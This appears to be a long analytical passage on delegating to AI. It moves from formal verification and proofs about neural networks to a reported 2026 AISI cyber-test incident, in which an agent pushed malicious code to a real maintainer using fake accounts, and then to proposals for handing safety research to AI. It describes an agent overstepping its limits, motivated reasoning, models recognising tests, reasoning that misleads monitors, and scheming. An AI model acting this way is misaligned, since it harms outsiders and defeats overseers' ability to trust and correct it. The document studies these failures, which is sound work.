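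For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day to stay below some small limit. An untrusted AI system could then design the pump's program and prove that it meets the limit, and the checker would allow the program into the pump only if the proof was valid.

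The proof holds inside the equations. Let δ be the chance that, on a given day, the patient's body does something the equations exclude. Harm can happen while the model holds, with a probability of at most ε, or when the model fails, so

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the guarantee limits the risk to about one in a thousand. Better proofs reduce only ε. Estimating δ requires observing patients, and by the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 days without a surprise to show that surprises happen less than once in a thousand days. The statistical limits on what a driverless car's track record can show therefore also apply to how well anyone can know the world model.

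In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people most want to rule out depend on things too complex to model, such as what an unfamiliar piece of DNA would do in a human body. Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting state of the physical world completely enough for a strong guarantee, and doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier before the dangers arrive.

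A defender can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. The equations for the pump could allow for any absorption rate within a wide range, which would make δ smaller but require the pump to run more conservatively. This works well for physical processes that people understand and can bound, but poorly for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody has useful equations for what a person will do after reading a paragraph. Dickson's last objection looks weaker now than in 2024, at least for software, because AI systems have made the proofs far easier to produce.

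Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on the idea, at the British research agency ARIA. The Beneficial AI Foundation of Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, planned to verify Signal, starting with abstract models of its protocols and of possible attackers, according to the foundation's slides. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, published that November, are the most impressive result so far in this spirit. They connect security properties, such as keeping old messages secret after someone steals a key, to the machine code itself. But the proofs model only a processor and a mathematically defined attacker, so they don't cover someone who reads a message over the user's shoulder.

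### Why "a good decision" is hard to specify

Cryptography suits formal verification because committees have already published exact standards for it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning a standard into a formal specification and then proving that the code matches it. Most software has no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break a program's implicit rules. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because they don't crash the program.

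Decisions about people are even harder to specify. Suppose Utah wanted a proof that an AI system renews prescriptions well. The specification could say that the system must renew a drug only when the benefit outweighs the harm, but the program has no input that measures benefit. It could allow renewal only when the patient reports no side effects, but some patients don't report them. Or it could require the decision that expert doctors would make, but experts often disagree, as MYCIN's judges did. Each version either uses a term that the program can't evaluate or replaces it with a rule that is sometimes wrong. A proof would establish only that the system follows the rule, even in the cases where the rule is wrong.

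Limits on a decision are much easier to specify than its quality. A short conventional program could stand between the AI system and the pharmacy and block any drug that is not on the approved list, or any supply of more than 90 days. People could verify that program completely without understanding the neural network behind it, just as they can check a proof without knowing how it was found. Formal verification can therefore keep an AI system within the kind of decision that people meant to delegate to it.

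Even such limits need careful wording. A rule that no renewal may exceed 90 days still allows two renewals on the same morning, for a total of 180 days' supply. This is the same mistake as proving that a library is safe for a single read when a program may read from it repeatedly.

### Proofs about neural networks

Mathematical proof can also be applied to a neural network itself. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, did this for small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that are either on or off for a given input. Once it is fixed which units are on, the calculation is simple algebra, but there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. The Reluplex method rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. It could prove, for instance, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, a network advises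 a strong turn to the right.

That property is easy to write down because the inputs are a few numbers, such as distance, angle and speed. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Proofs about image networks therefore usually establish something narrower, such as that no small change in the brightness of the pixels in one particular photograph will change its label. That label may still be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same person from another angle.

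Language models also have too many possible inputs to test one by one. A network that only picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible prompts of a thousand fragments. A proof has to cover them without testing each one, which requires knowing why the network gives the answers it does.

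*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, proves minimum accuracies for small networks trained to pick the largest number. Understanding a network better allowed shorter proofs, but shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries, where every instruction has a known meaning. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a large language model, so for now, a principal who insists on a proof that such a model will decide well is in effect refusing to delegate to it.

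### Debugged for one world

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky doubted that perfect programs were the right goal. He argued in *Smart Machines* (1996) that even if programmers completely debugged a program for one application, someone would eventually use it for another purpose in a new environment, and "new bugs would surely appear". The idea of working perfectly makes sense only in a closed world whose assumptions never change, but in the real world other people keep changing things.

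This is a serious problem for the demand that people debug a system before delegating to it, because they can never finish debugging it. Waymo's cars passed school buses after a software update and drove into closed freeway lanes. A verified library can fail in the same way when someone calls its functions in an order the proof didn't cover.

Machine-checked proofs improve on debugging here. The theorem about xv6 states its assumptions about the processor and memory, so an engineer who wants to run the kernel on a different machine can check beforehand whether the proof applies. Assumptions can be wrong as well as out of date. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard RISC-V model that their proof relied on, but they could fix it. When proofs take little work to produce, engineers can also prove each new version of a program afresh, whereas a new version of a car's software has been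 driven few miles when it is released.

Minsky's remedy was to imitate people, who seldom depend on one method. Someone can recognise a friend by face, voice or walk, and learns when each is likely to fail, so none has to be perfect. This suggests that people who delegate decisions to an unverified system should surround it with verified limits, tests and people who can stop it. The approach works best when those who build the limits know where the system will act, but a general AI agent can write code, open accounts and contact strangers, and so can put itself in settings they did not anticipate.

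## An AI agent that attacked a real software project in a test

In July 2026, an AI agent went outside a test exercise and attacked a stranger's software project. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well several models could break into computers. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code.

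The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. Mythos 5 had plenty of ability, but nobody had established how it would behave when the task had no permitted solution.

### What the institute handed over

UK AISI trusted the agent to make its own decisions. Nobody approved its steps one by one, and it could use its hacking skills on the open internet. The institute ran the exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 it attempted.

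The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their normal practice at the time. They had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. They learned of the problem on 28 July, when AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

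AISI had also set up the exercise wrongly, so that it had no apparent solution, and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, it said that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. A human security tester who got stuck would probably have reported that the exercise was broken. Such a tester doesn't need to be told not to deceive outsiders, just as Joshua Greene's imaginary employee doesn't need to be told not to murder anyone.

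eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* points out that the public cannot use the models under these conditions. One in five therefore roughly estimates how often the model misbehaves when only its own training restrains it, not how often ordinary users will see it misbehave. A principal needs that figure before relying on a model's good behaviour in place of other safeguards.

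### Replaying the attack with the facts made plain

Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake. In its written reasoning, the notes a model produces between actions, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers did not know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent attacked because it lacked information, clearer information should have prevented the attack.

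To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run from just before the agent submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so at intervals the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. They then added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays with no added details, 25 with two, and so on up to all 16. A simulator imitated the internet's responses, so the agent's actions didn't affect anyone.

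With all 16 details added, Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 replays, so by the rule of three its chance of stopping was probably below 12%. The investigators then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

The investigators also questioned the model directly at the same point in the task. Once the summary contained about four of the added details, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So it could reach the right conclusion when asked, but it still attacked when left to continue the task.

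Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The replays also began with an attack already under way, and a model may be more likely to continue a bad plan than to start one.

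When Mythos 5 did answer that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. It pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files too. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign of fakery, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. It also argued that the maintainer could not be real because a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real stranger, which treated the rule against attacking outsiders as evidence that it was not breaking that rule.

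Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument the model made, all of which favoured carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models used them less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model's conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish the task.

Decision theory assumes that an agent acts on its beliefs, so a person who learns what it believes and wants can predict what it will do. That assumption fails for an agent that says one thing and does another. A person could ask Mythos 5 about the harm, get the right answer, and still be wrong to let it do the task unsupervised.

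### Newer models and the tests they recognise

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises to test whether the attack was an isolated event. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

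| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
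| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually gave up because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 usually gave up because it could not find a way to succeed. A more skilful version of GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often, as OpenAI's two later models did.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but their reasoning mentioned much more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment. That possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. The newer models may have better aims, or they may be better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they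 could not confidently attribute it to better alignment.

A simple model shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose an AI system recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests are informative about what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, so after n tests without an attack, the rule of three gives

attack rate outside tests < 3 / (n(1 − a))

Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs. If it never recognised a test, that would put its attack rate below 1%. If it recognised nine tests in ten, only 30 runs would count, and the limit would rise to 10%. If it recognised all of them, the runs would set no limit at all. Even the 1% limit is too low, because the 300 runs repeated 100 scenarios three times and were not fully independent.

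Nobody can measure *a* directly. Mythos 5 rarely wrote about being in an alignment test, but when the investigators asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. The model isn't necessarily hiding anything, either. If its training included many exercises that looked like tests, it may have learned to behave well in such situations.

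This weakens Moor's argument that we can infer from a system's good performance that it is fit for the job. Waymo's crash figures come from real passenger journeys, but evidence about an AI agent's worst behaviour comes mostly from staged situations, because no responsible tester would deliberately let it attack real people.

Doubting that a test is real can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tools' outputs as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might attack less often if it took them to be real. But Mythos 5 called real people simulated, and OpenAI found signs that a model took its situation for a simulation in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic. A model that attacks only when it takes its situation for a simulation can therefore still attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even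 when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On that view, a test can give good reason to distrust a model but much weaker reason to trust it.

### How capable the agents are

Lack of ability is no longer the main reason to keep such agents from doing long tasks alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

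Agents, then, meet the capability condition on average for much software work. But an agent's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, which is too often for any work that people can't check as reliably as a proof.

Consistency is a separate problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models' scores fell from at least 96% to about 86% when every try had to be right. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do without showing how badly it can perform.

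Rare mistakes matter more in long tasks. In another incident, which Anthropic investigated separately, Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in one run. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, an agent would need an error rate below about one in 37,000 actions to have a 95% chance of completing that many without a serious mistake. To establish that rate, a tester would have to watch about 110,000 actions without seeing a serious mistake, and those actions would have to resemble the ones the agent will take in use.

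Greater ability can also make an agent more dangerous before it makes it more trustworthy. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, and attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may simply have overcome obstacles that stopped the weaker ones. This raises L, the loss from a misaligned delegate, in the formula L / (G + L), so the principal needs more confidence in the delegate's aims.

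### What people can do in place of debugging

A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could find and change the rule at fault, but no single rule made Mythos 5 attack the maintainer, so its developers had to look for the fault indirectly. Anthropic described the methods in a September 2026 assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic thinks the machines all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for threats.

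Tests before release had not revealed this behaviour. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The company later realised that it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests differ in their set-up and in what they count as an attack, but the hundredfold difference for Mythos 5.1 is a reason not to rely on either figure in other situations. UK AISI had warned in 2025 that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotaged its users' work only when it was confident of success.

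Reading the model's reasoning misled Anthropic at first. In July the company concluded from its models' reasoning that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It revised that view after a fuller assessment that used several methods. In one experiment, investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

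In Anthropic's tests, the model's reasoning also misled a monitor that reads such reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed this incident because it concluded that nothing real was at stake. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic tested them on a kind of incident it already knew about.

Mythos 5's answers depended on when and how the investigators questioned it. It acknowledged possible effects on the real world in up to 88% of its answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described their question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases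 and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, should avoid this problem because it does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic used one tool that translates the activity into paragraphs of text and another that scores how closely it matches particular words. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. But the first tool can produce false explanations, the second produces only single words, and Anthropic still trusted the model's reasoning and answers more than either tool's results. Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors in daily use at Anthropic, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can raise an alarm for people to investigate, but the absence of an alarm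 is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Replaying a run with one change comes closest to ordinary debugging, because it can show what affects the behaviour. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the point where the model might act.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
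|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

The model followed the instruction when it had just read it, but often stopped following it after a few turns of its own activity. This may help explain why the details that AISI's investigators added to a long summary had so little effect. When Anthropic added to the latest tool output an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

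The last method is to train the model again. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured reasoning that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported that reasoning, but they call their own evidence indirect. Anthropic found such reasoning in records of the training, but it did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of that theory. The company found no single root cause, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

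Developers can therefore make a fault rarer without knowing what causes it. This helps, but the Go program's developers could do the same, and attackers still found new ways to beat the program. Without knowing the cause, nobody can predict which untried situation will bring the fault back. If the verification condition requires people to trace faults and fix them for good, no agent of this kind meets it. A weaker version would require developers to measure known faults, reduce them and have a good chance of noticing new ones in time. The 2026 incidents suggest that developers were not yet meeting even the weaker version, since AISI noticed the attack only after data had left its system, and Anthropic needed several searches to find all four of its own incidents.

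### Rules for when to act, ask or refuse

Someone who cannot determine an AI agent's aims can still limit what it is allowed to do. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the actions an agent may take without asking. The agent asks first if an action is at the boundary of the envelope, and it refuses or refers the matter to someone with authority if the action is outside it.

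Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Even then it only holds a fare and drafts a message, because a hold is easy to release. It asks when the increase is close to the limit, and it may not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

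An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions. It has to fit what the principal meant, rest on admissible and up-to-date information, follow a permitted method, and fall within the agent's authority. An agent can seldom be certain of all four, so Armesto and Kolb let it act only when

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

Here R is the severity of the action, and the threshold α rises with it. Suppose the four conditions are independent and an agent is 95% sure of each. The chance that all four hold is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%. That might be enough to hold a fare, but if the threshold for deleting a company's records is 99%, the agent would have to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

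The rules also have to cover sequences of actions. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not do both for the same payment. Opening an account, proposing a change to a project and commenting on it are all ordinary actions online. Mythos 5 combined them into a campaign against the maintainer, and rules applied to each step separately might have allowed most of it.

Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, and both are executives of a company that develops software of this kind. The July attack also shows a weakness in their scheme if the agent estimates the probabilities. Mythos 5 was very good at finding reasons why its target was part of the exercise, so it would probably have placed the attack inside its own envelope. Anthropic's experiment with fresh copies suggests that a separate model could make the estimate instead, if it were shown the proposed action and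 the raw evidence but not the agent's reasoning. That model might still make the same mistakes as the agent, since the 79% in Anthropic's experiment is far from perfect.

The firmest limits do not depend on any model's judgement. A network that connects only to machines on a list will block an attack on any other machine, however persuasive the agent is, and the program that enforces the list can be simple enough for people to prove correct. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. But an agent confined to a list cannot do work that requires the open internet, such as finding and comparing new suppliers.

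For that kind of work, the principal has to depend partly on the agent to ask questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database. It also proposes training agents to stop and question a request that breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context. But training often makes models more likely to comply, and so less likely to challenge an instruction.

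Asking also creates work for people. If an agent that took 1,881 actions asked about one in twenty of them, someone would have to answer about 94 questions, and would probably soon start approving actions without much thought. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that approval is no better than a rubber stamp if nobody could check the reasons behind it. Explanations alone do not solve this. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso therefore wants each important choice to come with a condition, testable by a third party, under which the agent would have chosen differently.

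In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 answered that it would not take its next step if the target were real, which was effectively a condition for stopping. It put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When the investigators asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% and continued. The condition was a good one, and a person could have checked it by finding out who owned the target. It failed as a safeguard because the agent itself decided whether the condition applied.

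Rules that let an agent refuse a task are effective only if whoever assigned the task will accept a refusal. In AISI's exercise, the agent should have reported that it could not do the task within the limits set for it, but a scoring system that counts only captured data would record that as a failure. Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. A company that gives an agent a sales target or a deadline could similarly decide in advance to accept "not possible within the rules" as an answer, and occasionally set tasks for which it is the only right one.

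## Handing AI safety research to AI

Some AI safety researchers hope to hand nearly all of their job to AI agents, including testing new models for dangerous behaviour, finding the causes, changing how developers train the models, and advising on when to build more capable ones. Each generation of AI would be responsible for making the next one safe. An AI company would be the principal, but people everywhere could suffer if the agents did the job badly.

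Joshua Clymer, one of these researchers, argued in February 2025 that the gravest risks come from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, which people would struggle to evaluate. They have a better chance of evaluating a system about as capable as they are. Clymer therefore wanted people to concentrate on making that system trustworthy and let it deal with its successors. If its agents worked ten times as fast as people, they could do five years of research in six months.

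In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described a similar hope that AI systems will themselves work out how people can control superintelligence as the systems rapidly improve. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of allowing that control on its own.

A company could also hand over the job without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. Someone who had to approve them all in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. That person would keep the formal authority, but nobody would know if the agents faked a safety result.

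### Why the results are hard to check

Some safety research is easy to check. If an agent claims that a new training method halves the rate of a known fault, people can try the method and measure the rate. It is much harder to check an agent's advice on whether a more capable model is safe to train, or on how a company should divide its time between safety and staying ahead of rivals. There are no known correct answers to compare the advice with, and people cannot safely test it by training a model that might be dangerous.

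People can delegate proofs to an untrusted AI system because checking a proof takes far less effort than producing one. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that this advantage can disappear in research that depends on messy concepts and a lot of background. If a project would take people several years, they might need years, or at least many months, to judge whether an AI system had done it well.

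Training can also teach a system to please its judges. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a warning from Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that training on people's ratings rewards a system for scoring well, not necessarily for helping. One critic of Clymer's plan imagined a foundation that thinks powerful AI is decades away and holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes. Its judges keep giving the prize to essays that call the danger even smaller than the foundation had thought. An AI system trained on those verdicts would learn to write essays that reassure the foundation, and it would get better at this as it became more capable.

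Clymer proposed training agents on how people improve their opinions over time, rather than on their current opinions. Developers would watch how an agent revises its views in response to new evidence. If it does so as sensibly as the most reasonable people would, and isn't hiding its aims, then after the equivalent of many years' work it should reach conclusions about as good as people would have reached. This is plausible for a few steps. But people can check only a small sample of short steps, and the plan depends on the agent's judgement staying good through thousands of steps in a row, on questions where nobody would notice a mistake.

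### More capable and more trustworthy than the people replaced

Clymer would hand AI safety research to AI agents on two conditions. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning they are about as safe as they appear and will stay that way until the job is done.

These two are close to the capability and verification conditions, but they compare the agents with the people who would otherwise do the work. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and could collude with a misaligned system, so keeping them is not automatically safer. But agents could do better than people and still be dangerous. If people had a 40% chance of letting a disaster happen and the agents had a 35% chance, the agents would pass Clymer's test.

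Developers could check the agents' capability much as employers do, by questioning them and using them in daily work for several months. They could also remove a recent year's safety research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. Clymer expected capability to be the easier of the two conditions to establish. But the job also requires staying alert to dangers that nobody has thought of, and rediscovering a known result is weak evidence of that skill.

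To show that the agents are trustworthy, Clymer prefers to argue that they behave well in tests and are not faking it. If an agent behaves well in tests that resemble the real task, a sudden change when the task begins would need an explanation. Someone might have tampered with its training or might trick it during the task, or the agent might have been hiding its aims. If developers can rule out these explanations, they can expect the good behaviour to continue.

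A system can also fail at a new task without having faked anything. A kind and honest musician might ruin a country's economy if someone put her in charge of it. Clymer accepts that developers must separately show that the agents have the necessary skills, and expects the agents to follow instructions instead of settling new moral problems for themselves.

The real task might amount to years of human work, which is longer than any practical test. Clymer would have the agents start with work close to what people have tested, then keep testing one another as the work gets harder. He compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but goes over the edge after a large one. If the tasks change gradually enough, the agents can correct each small fault before the next one appears.

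This works only if different agents have different faults. Suppose five agents review a piece of research and each has a one-in-five chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it one time in five. A persuasive but mistaken argument could likewise mislead every copy, just as one faulty update affected every Waymo car.

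Clymer also suggests using AI agents, under human supervision, to study whether to hand over the job. The agents would do the work that the company's own researchers would have done with several more years. If they concluded that further study was unlikely to change the answer, people would have little reason to keep studying it themselves. The researchers would check selected parts of the record rather than read all of it, for example to see whether the agents had considered a particular objection.

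Spot checks are good at revealing careless work but poor at revealing sabotage. If an agent corrupted ten pages of a 100,000-page record, someone who read 1,000 pages at random would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the corrupted ones. Clymer would therefore use other AI systems to direct people to suspicious passages, and would plant errors to see how many the process catches.

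Incentives might help too, since they are partly why people behave well at work. A company could promise its agents a share of its profits, or pay them for reporting one another's misbehaviour. The agents would have to believe the promise and want the reward, and Clymer thinks incentives give less assurance than evidence of alignment. He also considers whether other agents could keep misaligned ones in check, but only as a second layer of defence.

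In early 2025, Clymer expected developers to be able to make strong arguments for a handover within a couple of years, a period that is nearly over. His preferred argument requires developers to rule out faking, but the tests that followed the attack by Mythos 5 could not establish whether newer models had better aims or were only better at recognising tests.

### What the first systems would need

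Greenblatt calls the handover "deference". AI systems would do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, deal with outside threats such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People would still make the long-run moral choices and keep the power to correct the systems or shut them down.

Above all, the systems must not be scheming, which means hiding their own aims and behaving well to gain trust or power. Greenblatt mostly considers what a company would need besides preventing scheming. For a company that follows the usual course, he thinks slightly more of the risk comes from systems that aren't scheming but lack the wisdom, skill or alignment for the job than from scheming. For a careful company with months to spare, he thinks scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk.

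Greenblatt thinks a reasonable target for AI systems doing safety research is judgement as good as that of top human experts in safety research and strategy. These experts disagree strongly about what to do, so that level of judgement may not be good enough, but he thinks it probably is. He expects that poor choices within the range of sensible expert opinion might make the work five times slower without ruining it, and that AI systems could pursue several experts' approaches at once.

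A critic replied that the experts themselves don't act on a mixture of their views. Some help AI companies and others try to stop them, each following their own view. A system that combined their ways of thinking might also inherit any biases they share. This is a serious difficulty because the experts disagree about whether to build more capable systems at all, and a wrong answer to that question could do much more harm than slowing safety research.

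The systems also have to do good work when nobody can grade it. Companies have a commercial reason to correct faults that customers notice, but much less reason to improve a system's answers to questions with no visible right answer. Greenblatt worries that a system might do the equivalent of 30 years' work and make far less progress than people would have made in that time. This could happen even if the system were not scheming, because training might never have taught it to do such work well.

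The AI must also keep behaving well over time. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do twelve and a half years of human work in three months. The copies could talk one another into a delusion, and people might not understand the work well enough to notice.

Greenblatt is hopeful mainly because he thinks the first systems don't need to be perfect. If they are good enough, they will tend to make their successors better aligned, wiser and more competent than themselves, and those successors will do the same. He calls the set of systems for which this holds a "Basin of Good Deference", an image similar to Clymer's ball in a bowl.

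Whether each generation of AI removes or adds flaws matters a lot because the effect compounds. If each generation removes a fifth of the flaws it inherits, about 11% of the original flaws remain after ten generations, whereas if each adds a fifth, there are about six times as many as at the start. But a system with poor judgement may not recognise its own flaws, and could report an improvement while making its successor worse.

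Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. He guesses that systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers. But this estimate assumes a good start, which nobody yet knows how to achieve.

### Capable enough, but not much more

The argument against delegating to AI requires a minimum level of capability. Greenblatt adds a rough maximum, since he thinks people should defer only to systems slightly more capable than the job requires. More capable systems are more likely to be schemers, are harder to oversee, and would do more damage if stolen or misused.

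A company might want a more capable system because it would work faster, but the time people need to prepare limits the benefit. Suppose people need four months to make a system trustworthy, and the system then has 20 months' worth of human work to do. The whole process takes five months if the system works at 20 times human speed, and just over four months at 500 times. The slower system could also decide later whether to hand the work over to a more capable one, after much more study than people have time for.

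A company may not be able to choose a system like this. AI systems have uneven abilities, and one with good enough judgement might already be far better than any human at hacking or persuasion. The job might also require learning from scarce evidence as efficiently as a top expert does. A system that could learn that efficiently and study far more material than a person can in a lifetime might soon surpass everyone. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, but says his uncertainty makes deference less attractive.

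He therefore suggests focusing on the abilities that safety research needs and companies might neglect, such as reasoning about unclear concepts and making decisions with little feedback. Developers could train some of these on tasks that people can score, such as forecasting, and hope that the skill transfers.

### Tests that a schemer would pass

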